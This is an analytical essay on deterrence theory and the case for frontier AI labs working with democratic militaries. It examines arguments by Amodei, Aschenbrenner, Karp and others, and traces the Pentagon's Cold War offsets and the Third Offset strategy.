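# AI military superiority as deterrence: the argument for frontier labs working with democratic militaries

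## Deterrence, military superiority and frontier AI: the basic ideas

Deterrence means trying to persuade a rival not to act by making it expect a worse result from acting than from holding back. Vick (1983), in *Some Thoughts on Deterrence*, finds an early statement of the idea in Thucydides, where an envoy from Corcyra tells the Athenians that an alliance will make their enemies hesitate to attack. Deterrence became central to Western strategy only after 1945, when nuclear weapons made winning a major war seem little better than losing one. In the 2020s, some leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI argue that their systems should strengthen the armed forces of the United States and its allies, because democracies with a clear lead in AI could deter autocracies from aggression.

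That argument depends on how AI would affect a foreign government's decision. Judging it requires some terms from deterrence theory, most of which date from the 1950s and 1960s, and a rough idea of what the AI systems are.

### Deterrence and compellence

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence, which means using threats or force to make a rival do something or stop something already begun. They differ in who has to move. A driver who parks across a road deters, since a collision will happen only if the oncoming driver chooses it. An oncoming driver who wants the road cleared has a harder job, because he must make a crash look unavoidable unless the parked car moves. Unlike a deterrent threat, which can stand indefinitely, a compellent threat also needs a deadline.

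Compellence often fails. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, reports that the political scientist Alexander Downes reviewed five empirical studies and put its success rate at about 35 percent. Before an invasion, a defender succeeds if nothing happens. Once the invader's troops are ashore and dug in, the defender has to compel them to leave, and the invader can wait.

Deterrence and compellence differ from destroying a rival's forces because they leave the decision with the rival. Biddle quotes the political scientist Karl Mueller's remark that deterrence "happens in the mind of the potential aggressor".

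There are two main ways to influence that decision. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, for instance with missiles that can sink landing ships before they reach the beach. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains even if the attack succeeds, such as bombing, blockade or nuclear retaliation. The political scientist Glenn Snyder worked out this distinction around 1960, and Yamashita uses it as part of the framework for studying NATO in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. In practice the two mix. NATO had fewer ground troops than the Warsaw Pact, so, as Biddle notes, it relied heavily on American nuclear weapons for both denial and punishment.

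Most theorists consider denial more reliable than punishment. Forces already in an attacker's path are hard to overlook, and Snyder thought they were the surest sign that a defender values the territory. Punishment deters only if the attacker believes that the defender will retaliate later, perhaps at great risk to itself.

That doubt grows when the place under threat belongs to someone else. Preventing an attack on an ally or partner is called extended deterrence, and it includes any American effort to prevent an attack on Taiwan. The protector's forces may have to cross an ocean to fight near the attacker's home bases, and the attacker may also wonder whether the protector will come. Cold War strategists argued for years about whether an American president would sacrifice New York to defend Paris. Even the North Atlantic Treaty obliges each member only to take "such action as it deems necessary".

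Strategists also distinguish general from immediate deterrence. General deterrence is the standing effort to keep a rival from seriously considering an attack. Immediate deterrence is the attempt to stop a particular attack during a crisis, when a government may already have gone so far that backing down looks worse than fighting. In *Deterrence Now*, Patrick Morgan (2003) urged more attention to general deterrence, and Vick's account of how leaders think supports that advice. He argues that in ordinary times leaders do not calculate the value of a nuclear war because they do not consider it an option, but that a dramatic event or a gradual shift in the ratio of forces can make it one. A lasting lead in AI would presumably contribute mainly to general deterrence, as part of the background against which a rival makes its plans.

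### The attacker's choice

A short formula ties most of these ideas together. A state attacks if

p × V − C > H

where p is the chance of success, V the value of the prize, C the cost of the war and H the value of holding back. All four are the attacker's own estimates.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to an attacker, war brings losses of 50 whether won or lost, and holding back is worth 0. An attacker that sees a 70% chance of success expects 70 − 50 = +20, and goes to war. Denial that cuts the chance to 40% makes the expected value 40 − 50 = −10. Punishment that leaves the chance at 70% but raises the losses to 80 also gives 70 − 80 = −10. With the original losses of 50, the attacker is indifferent at a 50% chance of success, so a defender relying on denial alone deters the attack only if it brings the attacker's estimate below 50%.

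| Case | Chance, as the attacker sees it | Cost, as the attacker sees it | Value of attacking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deterrent | 70% | 50 | +20 | Attack |
| Denial | 40% | 50 | −10 | Hold back |
| Punishment, believed | 70% | 80 | −10 | Hold back |
| Punishment, doubted | 70% | 65 | +5 | Attack |
| Denial the attacker has not noticed | 70% | 50 | +20 | Attack |

The row on doubted punishment follows from a point in Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception*, which splits expected punishment into how much it would hurt and how likely it seems. The extra cost of 30 might stand for damage of 60 that the attacker thinks is 50% likely. If the attacker thinks the damage is only 25% likely, the extra cost falls to 15 and the attack is again worth making, even though the defender's bombers are as good as before.

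In the last row, the defender has fielded a capability that cuts the attacker's chance of success to 40%, but the attacker has not heard of it or does not believe in it. The attacker still estimates a 70% chance, so it starts a war that it will probably lose. The new capability helps the defender in the war but does not deter the attack.

Misjudgements of this sort have been common, and not only about weapons. Japan's leaders were certain in 1941 that the United States would fight if they attacked Pearl Harbor. But Jervis recounts that many of them thought the stakes were too low for an all-out American effort, and expected the United States to fight a limited war and then settle, leaving Japan in control of East Asia. Hitler likewise expected Britain and France to fight in September 1939 but doubted that they would go on once Poland had fallen, so he too underestimated the losses that war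 would bring.

A defender can also misjudge how much the attacker values the prize. If the prize in the example is worth 200 to the attacker instead of 100, a 40% chance of success yields 80 − 50 = +30, and denial that looked sufficient no longer deters the attack. Jervis describes something close to this in the Vietnam War. American officials in the 1960s worked hard to make their threats credible, but the problem was that North Vietnam wanted reunification enough to accept the war they were threatening. A threat can even encourage what it was meant to prevent. Theodore Roosevelt once warned that he would send troops to Cuba if the fighting there damaged American property. Both Cuban factions thought an intervention would help them, so they began harassing Americans.

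The value of holding back can change too. A government that expects to be attacked or coerced anyway might value it at −30, which makes an attack worth −10 the better choice. Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries an implied promise not to shoot someone who stops. Strategists call such a promise, when it is believable, assurance. A state that watches a rival grow stronger may stop believing the rival's promise and consider a preventive attack, meant to stop a future shift in power.

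This arithmetic cannot predict a war. Vick, who works through similar sums, warns that the numbers are arbitrary and that real leaders have neither the time nor the inclination to calculate this way. He also cites psychological evidence that people treat very small probabilities as zero. A threat of utter destruction may therefore fail to deter an attacker who thinks it is almost certainly a bluff, although under the formula it should succeed. The formula is still useful for asking which of the four quantities a new weapon or AI system would change, and whether the rival would notice.

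### From a technological lead to a deterred rival

A technological lead means having better equipment or software than a rival. Military superiority is the ability to defeat a given rival in a given theatre. Deterrence succeeds only if the rival chooses not to attack. A state can have a technological lead without military superiority, and it can have military superiority and still fail to deter its rival.

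In 1944, Germany had the first jet fighter in regular combat service and the first long-range ballistic missile, but it was short of fuel and trained pilots, and it lost the war the next year. Technology is only one part of fighting strength. *Comparing Deterrence in Europe and Asia* (2021), a study from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, lists training, morale, leadership, doctrine and geographic position alongside weapons among the factors that can make a smaller force better than a larger one. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders, reports a similar view from former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig. He thinks AI's effect on a military depends less on the technology than on how well the organisation absorbs it.

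The United States clearly had military superiority over Iraq in 1990, but this did not deter Iraq from invading Kuwait. The following year, a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in about six weeks. Deterrence failed partly because the United States had been unwilling to show beforehand that it would fight for Kuwait, so Iraq's leaders gave little weight to American strength.

Deterrence can also work without superiority. Schelling cites the fifteenth-century Swiss, who deterred enemies partly by the way they lost battles. They refused to retreat from larger armies and took no prisoners, so even a victory over them brought heavier losses than most rulers would accept. Military superiority is neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence, though it helps when a rival can see it and expects to face it.

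### Frontier models and the models inside drones

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. These models are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. The lab sets those numbers by training the network on enormous amounts of text, computer code and images, using many thousands of specialised chips. A single trained model can write software, translate documents, summarise intelligence reports and draft a supply plan. It can also work as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps and using other programs to do so.

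The AI inside an attack drone is usually much smaller and more specialised than a frontier model. It may have only one job, such as picking out a vehicle in a camera image and keeping the drone pointed at it for the last stretch of flight. It runs on a small chip on board because jamming can cut the radio link to a pilot or a data centre. A vision model of this kind may have a few million parameters, while the largest general-purpose models have hundreds of billions or more. A competent engineering team can train a drone's vision model without help from a frontier lab.

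Pruet and colleagues similarly distinguish systems that plan, reason and coordinate from applications such as image recognition and late-phase targeting, though they note that the boundary is blurring. They grant that specialised models are already changing warfare, but think general ones may have greater potential to change the balance of power, because general-purpose advances have often mattered more than particular weapons. The marine chronometer, for example, was built for commercial navigation but let European navies reach places that had been safe from them. The paper presents the greater potential of general models as a possibility and stresses how uncertain the technology's future is. The distinction affects the case for involving labs such as OpenAI, which sells general models. If the capabilities that deter an invasion turn out to be mostly cheap drones with small models on board,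 frontier labs have less to contribute than their leaders suppose.

As of December 2026, the most capable publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind.

US forces first used generative AI for routine tasks such as technical support and finding files. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for national security missions. The Pentagon did not name the missions, though it had earlier shown interest in using AI for intelligence analysis, campaigning and logistics. Frontier models have also moved onto classified networks, the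 closed systems where the armed forces keep secret intelligence and war plans.

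## The argument that frontier labs should arm democracies to deter autocracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the fullest case for providing frontier models to democratic militaries, developing it in three essays between October 2024 and June 2026. Others in the technology industry have made related arguments, although they disagree about what a lead in AI is for. Neither Amodei nor the others explain every step by which a better model would deter an attack.

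All three essays concern what Amodei calls powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeats his first essay's definition of it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He also calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Most of his claims about military power are about this kind of system, not the models that armed forces were using when he wrote.

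### The entente proposal

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is mostly about medicine, economic growth and other benefits of AI. He is less hopeful about war and government. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, since both sides in a conflict can use it, and he worries that better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats in particular. He therefore argues that democracies would have to secure the advantage when powerful AI arrives.

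Amodei's "current guess" at how to do this is an "entente strategy", a term from a then-forthcoming RAND Corporation paper. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its own supply chain, building up quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick. As the carrot, it would offer a share in the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition grew, its worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would be better off taking the same bargain and giving up competition with democracies to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

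An attacker goes to war if p × V − C > H. The stick lowers p, the chance of success, and the carrot raises H, the value of holding back. A government that expects new medicines and faster growth from peace has more to lose by going to war. Including the carrot is a strength of the proposal, since most arguments about AI and deterrence deal only with the stick.

But Amodei wants rivals to give up competing as well as show restraint. That would require them to change course, so this part of the entente is compellence, which is usually harder to achieve than deterrence. A rival government would also have to believe that the coalition would leave it alone afterwards, even though the coalition exists partly to promote democracy. Critics of the entente, including the physicist Max Tegmark, object mostly to the race it would involve.

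### Outclassing autocracies, within limits

By January 2026, Amodei was writing mainly about danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines one country's military controlling powerful AI while no other country has anything like it. He thinks the others could defend themselves about as well as mice could against humans. He describes swarms of millions or billions of armed drones, surveillance that could make sense of all the world's electronic communications, propaganda tailored to each person, and strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". He worries most about China's ruling party, because China combines strong AI research with an autocratic government and a working surveillance state.

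Amodei considers whether defences might keep pace, with drones fighting drones and AI protecting networks against AI. He replies that such defences would need AI about as capable as the attacker's, so the outcome depends on the balance of power in AI. That balance could shift suddenly because each generation of AI can help build the next, which might let the leader pull further ahead and become very hard to catch. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably protect a country that had fallen behind.

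The argument so far is that democracies should not fall behind autocracies. Amodei goes further and says they must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. He says Anthropic supplies AI to defence and intelligence agencies in the United States and allied democracies because of the need to resist autocracies, and he considers defending Ukraine and protecting Taiwan from cyberattacks high priorities.

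He also wants limits, because he ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors who might misuse it, ahead of AI companies such as his own. He compares an armed democracy to an immune system, which protects the body but can turn against it. He proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice have legitimate uses, but fears that a handful of people could one day run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

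Within weeks, two such limits had brought Anthropic into conflict with the US government. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, listed the department's uses of Claude, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The department wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use", but Amodei refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though he granted that they might one day prove critical to national defence. He continued to support military work despite the dispute over its terms. After President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei was still arguing for defending the country against China and Russia.

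In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei writes that a country with 100 million virtual geniuses could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to making drones, 10 million to weapons research and so on. He adds that a nation whose AI was three years behind might then resemble medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

The comparison leaves out the work of making weapons and training troops to use them. The Marines had rifles and landing craft because factories had made them, and they had trained with them. A three-year lead in AI models would give a country better designs and plans, but it would still have to build the weapons and retrain its forces before the lead ran out. Amodei is aware of at least part of this, since his proposals for mutual defence cover production as well as software. Members of his coalition would work together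 to ensure they had enough drones, AI-driven manufacturing, cyberdefences and computing power for classified work, and they would share intelligence gathered with AI.

The coalition of 2026 is otherwise much like the entente of 2024. Its members would share chips and deny them to adversaries, and countries could join if they were willing to meet its standards, which include safeguards against repression. Amodei wants courts, legislatures and senior officers to oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps by giving judges an off switch, and he would ban the weapons' domestic use. Ideally the whole world would join. If some governments stayed out, the coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them.

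### OpenAI's questions

OpenAI's paper on international security appeared in February 2026, between the second and third of these essays. In it, Pruet and colleagues aim to identify the technical questions that AI developers would have to answer before governments could plan sensibly. They do not argue for military superiority, and they decline to forecast when particular capabilities will arrive or how far they will go.

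None of the national security leaders interviewed felt able to predict AI's effects or knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described officials torn between warnings that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Several interviewees wanted closer cooperation with technology companies so that military and civilian leaders could learn what the systems do.

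The paper considers how AI might change relations between states by altering deterrence and the use of force, changing which resources make a country powerful, and helping governments understand their rivals. On deterrence, it concentrates on whether AI will speed up military science. Suppose that from 2030 AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The US Navy would then face detection methods from far beyond its planning horizon before the last of its twelve new Columbia-class nuclear missile submarines had gone to sea.

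Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI leave open whether anything like this will happen. They cite Microsoft's goal of fitting 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, but also a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could even slow science down, if it makes good predictions from flawed theories and researchers keep those theories for longer. Pruet and colleagues find the case for acceleration increasingly strong, but in February 2026 they knew of very few measurements.

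They also ask whether a country with ten times a rival's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster. Amodei assumes something like this in his comparison with Marines and swordsmen. If the advantage were small, or the leading country had spent heavily on the wrong kind of AI, its computing power might bring little military benefit, and it could even end up weaker than a rival that had invested more wisely.

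### Altman, Hassabis, Karp, Aschenbrenner and Schmidt

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been more definite than his company's researchers, but mostly about politics. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) describes a newspaper article in which Altman presented a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian governments, which he expected to keep the benefits to themselves. According to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he also warned that these governments would use a lead to spy on their citizens and attack other countries with cyberweapons. This is a reason to stay ahead of them, but Altman did not say that being ahead would stop them from starting a war.

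Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, came to military work reluctantly. When he joined Google, he obtained a promise that it would never use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. That promise no longer held by the time TIME published *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. According to Transformer, he co-wrote the February 2025 announcement that removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from Google's AI principles. He told Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that the benefits of any such use must "substantially outweigh" the risks of harm, but he does not claim that military superiority keeps the peace. In the same interview, he said that racing makes AI harder to keep safe, as Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reported.

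Alex Karp makes this claim. He is the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces but does not train frontier models. "Are we tough enough to scare our adversaries so we don't go to war?" he asked in an interview quoted by Fortune (2024). In April 2026 Palantir posted *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of a book by Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. It says that the atomic age is giving way to "a new era of deterrence built on A.I." and that Silicon Valley's engineers have an obligation to take part in national defence.

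The 22 points do not explain how AI would replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Nuclear weapons deter largely because every government knows what they would do to its cities, and the effects of software are less obvious. Karp and Zamiska also warn that adversaries will build AI weapons whatever Americans decide. That may be a good reason for Americans to build them too, but a country could do so and still fail to deter anyone.

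In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to estimate how large a lead would be necessary. *Situational Awareness*, his series of essays on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), starts from the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in that time. The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can win a war, but not that it can deter one, since the same technology had not kept Iraq out of Kuwait.

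Aschenbrenner concludes that AI labs have a duty to work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He proposes that once the United States has clearly won the race, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in their affairs. He admits that before then, states would have "tremendous" incentives to strike first.

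Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, regards that period as a reason not to seek dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper reported on by Fortune (2025), Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks opposed an American crash programme to build superhuman AI. Such a programme, they wrote in a passage quoted by Outlook Business, assumes that rivals will put up with a lasting imbalance "rather than move to prevent it". The three men also want deterrence, but to stop any state, including the United States, from bidding for dominance.

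### Six premises

The argument for lab participation, assembled from these texts, has six premises. Each supports a different claim, so it matters which of them is false.

1. **AI will be a main source of military power.** If it is not, a lead in AI leaves the military balance much as it was, and the rest of the argument has nothing to work with.
2. **Superior forces deter aggression.** If they do not, a coalition with better AI may win its wars but will still have to fight them.
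3. **The lead lasts long enough for armed forces to field what it makes possible.** If rivals catch up first, the coalition has a technological lead that never becomes military superiority. It might still need advanced AI to avoid falling behind.
4. **Rivals can see the lead and believe in it.** If they cannot, they plan as though it did not exist. The lead then helps the defender only once the fighting has begun.
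5. **Rivals respond by holding back, and not by striking.** If a rival would sooner fight now than face a stronger opponent later, the lead can cause the war, and more help from the labs makes that war more likely.
6. **The needed capabilities depend on frontier labs taking part.** If they do not, democracies may be able to deter autocracies with AI, but this gives labs no special reason to join in.

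The first five premises support the conclusion that democracies with a clear lead in AI can deter autocracies. Only the sixth connects this to what a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI should do. Someone could accept the first five and still think that drone makers and ordinary software firms can supply what deterrence requires. It is also possible to reject the fourth and still want labs to help, because secret capabilities can save soldiers' lives if deterrence fails and war breaks out.

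Amodei and Aschenbrenner argue mostly for the first premise and say much less about the second. Karp and Zamiska at least offer historical evidence, crediting American power with nearly a century without a war between great powers. But the great powers also had nuclear weapons for most of that time, so it is hard to tell how much superior conventional forces contributed.

Amodei bases the third premise on export controls and on AI's ability to speed up its own development. In January 2026 he estimated that China was several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity, and he expected the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within those years. If AI speeds up its own development, a temporary lead could become a lasting one. Otherwise, the coalition would have only a limited time to use its better models to build stronger militaries.

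The fourth premise gets the least attention. Neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner explains how a coalition would convince Beijing of a capability that exists mainly as software, or how it would do so without helping Beijing copy or counter it. Pruet and colleagues do raise the problem when they note that an adversary might be unable to detect advances made inside a small data centre.

Writers disagree about the fifth premise. Schmidt and his co-authors reject it as a basis for American policy. Aschenbrenner expects danger at first and a settlement once the lead is beyond doubt. Pruet and colleagues think it depends on how abruptly AI's benefits arrive. A state that is behind has little to gain by attacking if the benefits come gradually, but stronger reasons to attack if they come suddenly.

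The people who assert the sixth premise often have a commercial interest in it. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* points out that when Altman presents a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI, he implicitly presents companies like his as defenders of democracy. Commercial interest does not make the premise false, and Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But needing frontier labs is different from needing a particular one. When Amodei refused the department's terms in February 2026, he offered to help it move to another provider without disrupting its operations, which suggests that he thought the armed forces could replace Anthropic.

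### Four aims, one of which is deterrence

When Amodei sets out his strategy in the three essays, he mentions deterrence only in connection with nuclear weapons. He writes about defending democracies, defeating autocracies, containing them and degrading them from the inside. A policy that serves one of these aims can hinder another.

If deterrence fails, the aim becomes winning the war. The same forces can serve both aims, but a commander who wants to win may prefer to keep the best capabilities secret, and capabilities an adversary does not know about cannot deter it.

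Containing autocracies means limiting their power and reach, for instance by denying them chips and drawing other countries away from them. Chip controls help deterrence by denial because they can make a future attack less likely to succeed. Amodei's coalition would also use containment to limit how autocracies use AI on their own people. This is compellence again, because it requires those governments to stop doing something they already do.

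These aims also require different amounts of military strength. Forces that match the attacker's may be enough for deterrence by denial, especially if the attacker has to cross a sea. Making a government change how it rules its own people would probably take much more. So the case for outclassing autocracies rather than matching them rests more on containment than on deterrence.

Weakening autocracies from within is the aim that conflicts most with deterrence. In 2024 Amodei imagined dissidents carrying an AI adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. By 2026 he wanted democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A ruler who expects this has less reason to value peace, and may attack even when expecting to suffer for it.

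Aschenbrenner's deal avoids this difficulty, at least on paper, because it includes a promise not to interfere in other governments' affairs. Amodei's strategy has no such promise. He acknowledged in 2024 that balancing the carrot and the stick would take "extraordinarily wise decisions", but he does not explain how a coalition could offer a government a bargain while working to weaken it.

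## Offset strategies: from nuclear weapons to the Third Offset

Long before any AI company did, the Pentagon argued that better technology could deter larger rivals. An offset strategy is a plan to use a technological and organisational advantage to make up for a rival's greater numbers or closer position. Robert Work, deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, identified two such strategies from the Cold War and led a third, built around AI. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, he told an audience in Brussels that the United States would never try to match its opponents tank for tank. He thought that doing so would cost too much and that huge standing armies were wrong for democracies.

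### Two Cold War offsets

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, Soviet forces in Europe heavily outnumbered NATO's. *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015) gives Eisenhower's estimate that it would take 92 American and allied divisions to have any chance of stopping 175 Soviet ones. Europe was still rebuilding and Eisenhower wanted to balance the budget, so he cut military manpower and relied on nuclear weapons, in which the United States had a large lead. Because engineers had learned to make warheads small enough for the battlefield, Washington could threaten to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear strikes on the advancing troops. The main aim was denial, though a nuclear war in Germany might well have spread to Soviet cities.

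In Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), Work argues that this first offset succeeded because Soviet planners redesigned their offensive around it. They prepared armoured groups to break deep into NATO's rear before its leaders could use nuclear weapons. This suggests that they took the threat seriously, but not that it stopped them from attacking.

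By the 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range nuclear weapons, and American threats to use nuclear weapons first had become hard to believe. Planners considered neutron bombs and smaller warheads, but political leaders disliked the risk of escalation. In 1973 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a study that instead recommended conventional weapons with "near-zero miss", accurate enough to hit a tank directly and destroy it without a nuclear warhead.

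The Soviet army planned to attack in successive waves, most of which would start far behind the front. From 1977, defence secretary Harold Brown and his research chief, William Perry, had DARPA combine several new technologies into Assault Breaker, a system for hitting those rear waves. Airborne sensors would find the armoured columns, and ballistic missiles would scatter anti-tank munitions over them. Stealth aircraft, developed in the same period, were meant to get through Soviet air defences.

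DARPA demonstrated Assault Breaker in New Mexico in 1982 while the Soviets watched. By 1984 the head of their general staff, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, had concluded that such weapons could achieve the effects of tactical nuclear weapons. Work thinks that the Americans themselves did not fully understand what their weapons could do until the Gulf War of 1991, when only about 8 percent of the bombs they dropped were guided. So a military technology can affect a rival's thinking before its owner has fielded much of it. But Soviet officers already had a theory of this kind of warfare and could use their models to calculate the new weapons' effects.

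### Why parity worried the Pentagon

Other countries copied the second offset too. By 2014, in Work's judgement, China and Russia had reached rough parity with the United States in guided weapons and in the networks that find targets for them. Greg Grant, who worked under Work on the new strategy, argues in Octavian Manea's *Interview with Greg Grant* (2025) that parity is not enough even for a country that only wants to prevent an attack. With equal technology, the nearer and larger force has the advantage. China could mass its forces next to Taiwan, while the United States would have to bring its own across the Pacific and operate from a few ports and airfields within reach of Chinese missiles.

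American forces were also vulnerable because they relied on aircraft to deliver most of their explosives and assumed they would control the air before sending in ground troops. China and Russia had planned to fight without controlling the air, so they bought air defences and large numbers of missiles. Ylli Bajraktari, another of Work's former aides, adds in Manea's *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (2025) that the Gulf War coalition had spent months building up supplies at bases that nobody attacked. In a war with China, such bases would be among the first targets.

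This argument for superiority is strongest if American forces have to fight their way to the battlefield, and weaker if the defender's missiles are already in place, because then the invader has to make the dangerous crossing. Grant's account lends some support to this. Work's office wanted the army to take up land-based anti-ship missiles, so its staff slipped a line about the army's nineteenth-century coastal guns into a speech by defence secretary Chuck Hagel. Grant says the navy and air force preferred plans that required more ships and fighter jets.

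### Hagel's announcement and Work's theory of deterrence

Hagel announced the search for a third offset in November 2014 at the Reagan Library in California. Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches ‘Offset Strategy’* (2014) gives his priorities as robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing, including 3D printing. AI was not on the list by name. Hagel put Work in charge, reused the name of the 1973 research programme, and created an Advanced Capability and Deterrence Panel of senior officials from policy, intelligence, the armed services and weapons buying.

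The plan drew immediate criticism. The Heritage Foundation's *The Third Offset* called the speech "a rambling disappointment" and described the plan as an attempt to patch the growing gap between the forces' missions and their capabilities with new technology.

Work had a clearer purpose for the technology than Hagel's list suggests. He divided the problem of avoiding a great-power war into three parts. The first was strategic deterrence, which covered nuclear weapons and cyberattacks on a country's infrastructure, and where he wanted at least parity, with each side able to devastate the other. The second was conventional deterrence, where he wanted the United States to have a clear margin of superiority, which he called overmatch. The third was day-to-day competition, which governments had to keep from becoming too intense. The Third Offset dealt only with conventional deterrence, and Pellerin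 (2016) reports in *Offset strategy depends on deterring great powers, Work says* that the strategy's entire focus was deterring Russia and China.

Work reasoned that nuclear parity makes nuclear threats a poor answer to a limited conventional attack. An attacker might therefore hope to seize territory quickly, leaving the United States to accept the conquest or reverse it with great difficulty. To prevent this, American forces had to be able to find and destroy the attackers before they reached their objectives. Bajraktari calls this "deterrence by denial through conventional overmatch". It works mainly by lowering the attacker's estimate of its chance of success.

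The theory depends on the attacker noticing the defender's advantage. Work said that American advantages had to be evident as well as strong, and he expected more public demonstrations with allies, like the big NATO exercises of the Cold War. But according to Inside Defense, more than $6 billion of the $18 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on the Third Offset over five years was for classified capabilities. The Pentagon could not demonstrate those publicly, though secrecy is useful in a war and a rival may worry about what it cannot see.

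Work also said little about how the strategy would look from Beijing. He said its purpose was to preserve peace, but he wanted forces that could project power wherever and whenever America chose. A Chinese planner could reasonably see that as preparation for an attack.

### AI inside battle networks

Work called the system he wanted to improve a battle network, and his usual example was Britain's air defence in 1940. Radar stations and lookouts with binoculars reported approaching German bombers. Staff in underground command posts, linked by telephone, worked out what was happening and where to send the defenders. Fighters, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons then did the fighting. Work called these three parts the sensor grid, the command grid and the effects grid, and European-Security's *Deputy Secretary* (2016) adds a fourth grid for logistics and support.

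In 2015 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that AI and autonomy were close to giving military systems real advantages. It told Work that this was the one competition the United States had to dominate. Work and his staff adopted the hypothesis that the more AI and autonomy they put into each grid, the better the whole network would perform against a rival's. They began with five kinds of system:

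- **Learning machines**, which would find patterns in large amounts of data or react to cyberattacks too fast for people.
- **Human-machine collaboration**, in which computers would help commanders make decisions.
- **Assisted human operations**, such as exoskeletons and wearable electronics for soldiers.
- **Human-machine combat teaming**, in which crewed and uncrewed vehicles would fight together.
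- **Networked autonomous weapons**, including defences against large salvos of missiles.

One example of the first kind had impressed Work on a visit to Silicon Valley. A company's software had searched millions of social media posts about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, shot down over Ukraine in 2014. It found a photograph of a Russian missile launcher carrying all its missiles near the scene, another of a smoke trail rising from the same spot, and later pictures of the launcher leaving and crossing into Russia. Work thought similar software could give early warning of troops massing for a covert invasion.

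Work insisted that people would make every offensive decision to kill. Machines would act alone only where speed made human control impractical, as when 60 missiles approach a ship at two or three times the speed of sound. The navy's Aegis air defence system had included an automatic setting for such attacks since 1986. He also believed that democracies would be better at combining people with machines because they trust junior officers to improvise, whereas the Soviet Union had wanted its strike network to be fully automatic. He offered little evidence that today's autocracies would make the same choice.

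Work said in almost every speech that technology was only part of an offset. He compared the 2010s to the years between the world wars, when many countries had aircraft, radios and tanks, and the advantage went to those who found the best way to use them together. He revived war games to make officers think about new ways of fighting. At a meeting in Norfolk, Virginia, General H. R. McMaster said that the people who wrote operational concepts for the army, navy, air force and marines had never before sat in the same room. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry* reports that the first organisation the strategy produced was a centre for coordinating the defence of military and intelligence satellites.

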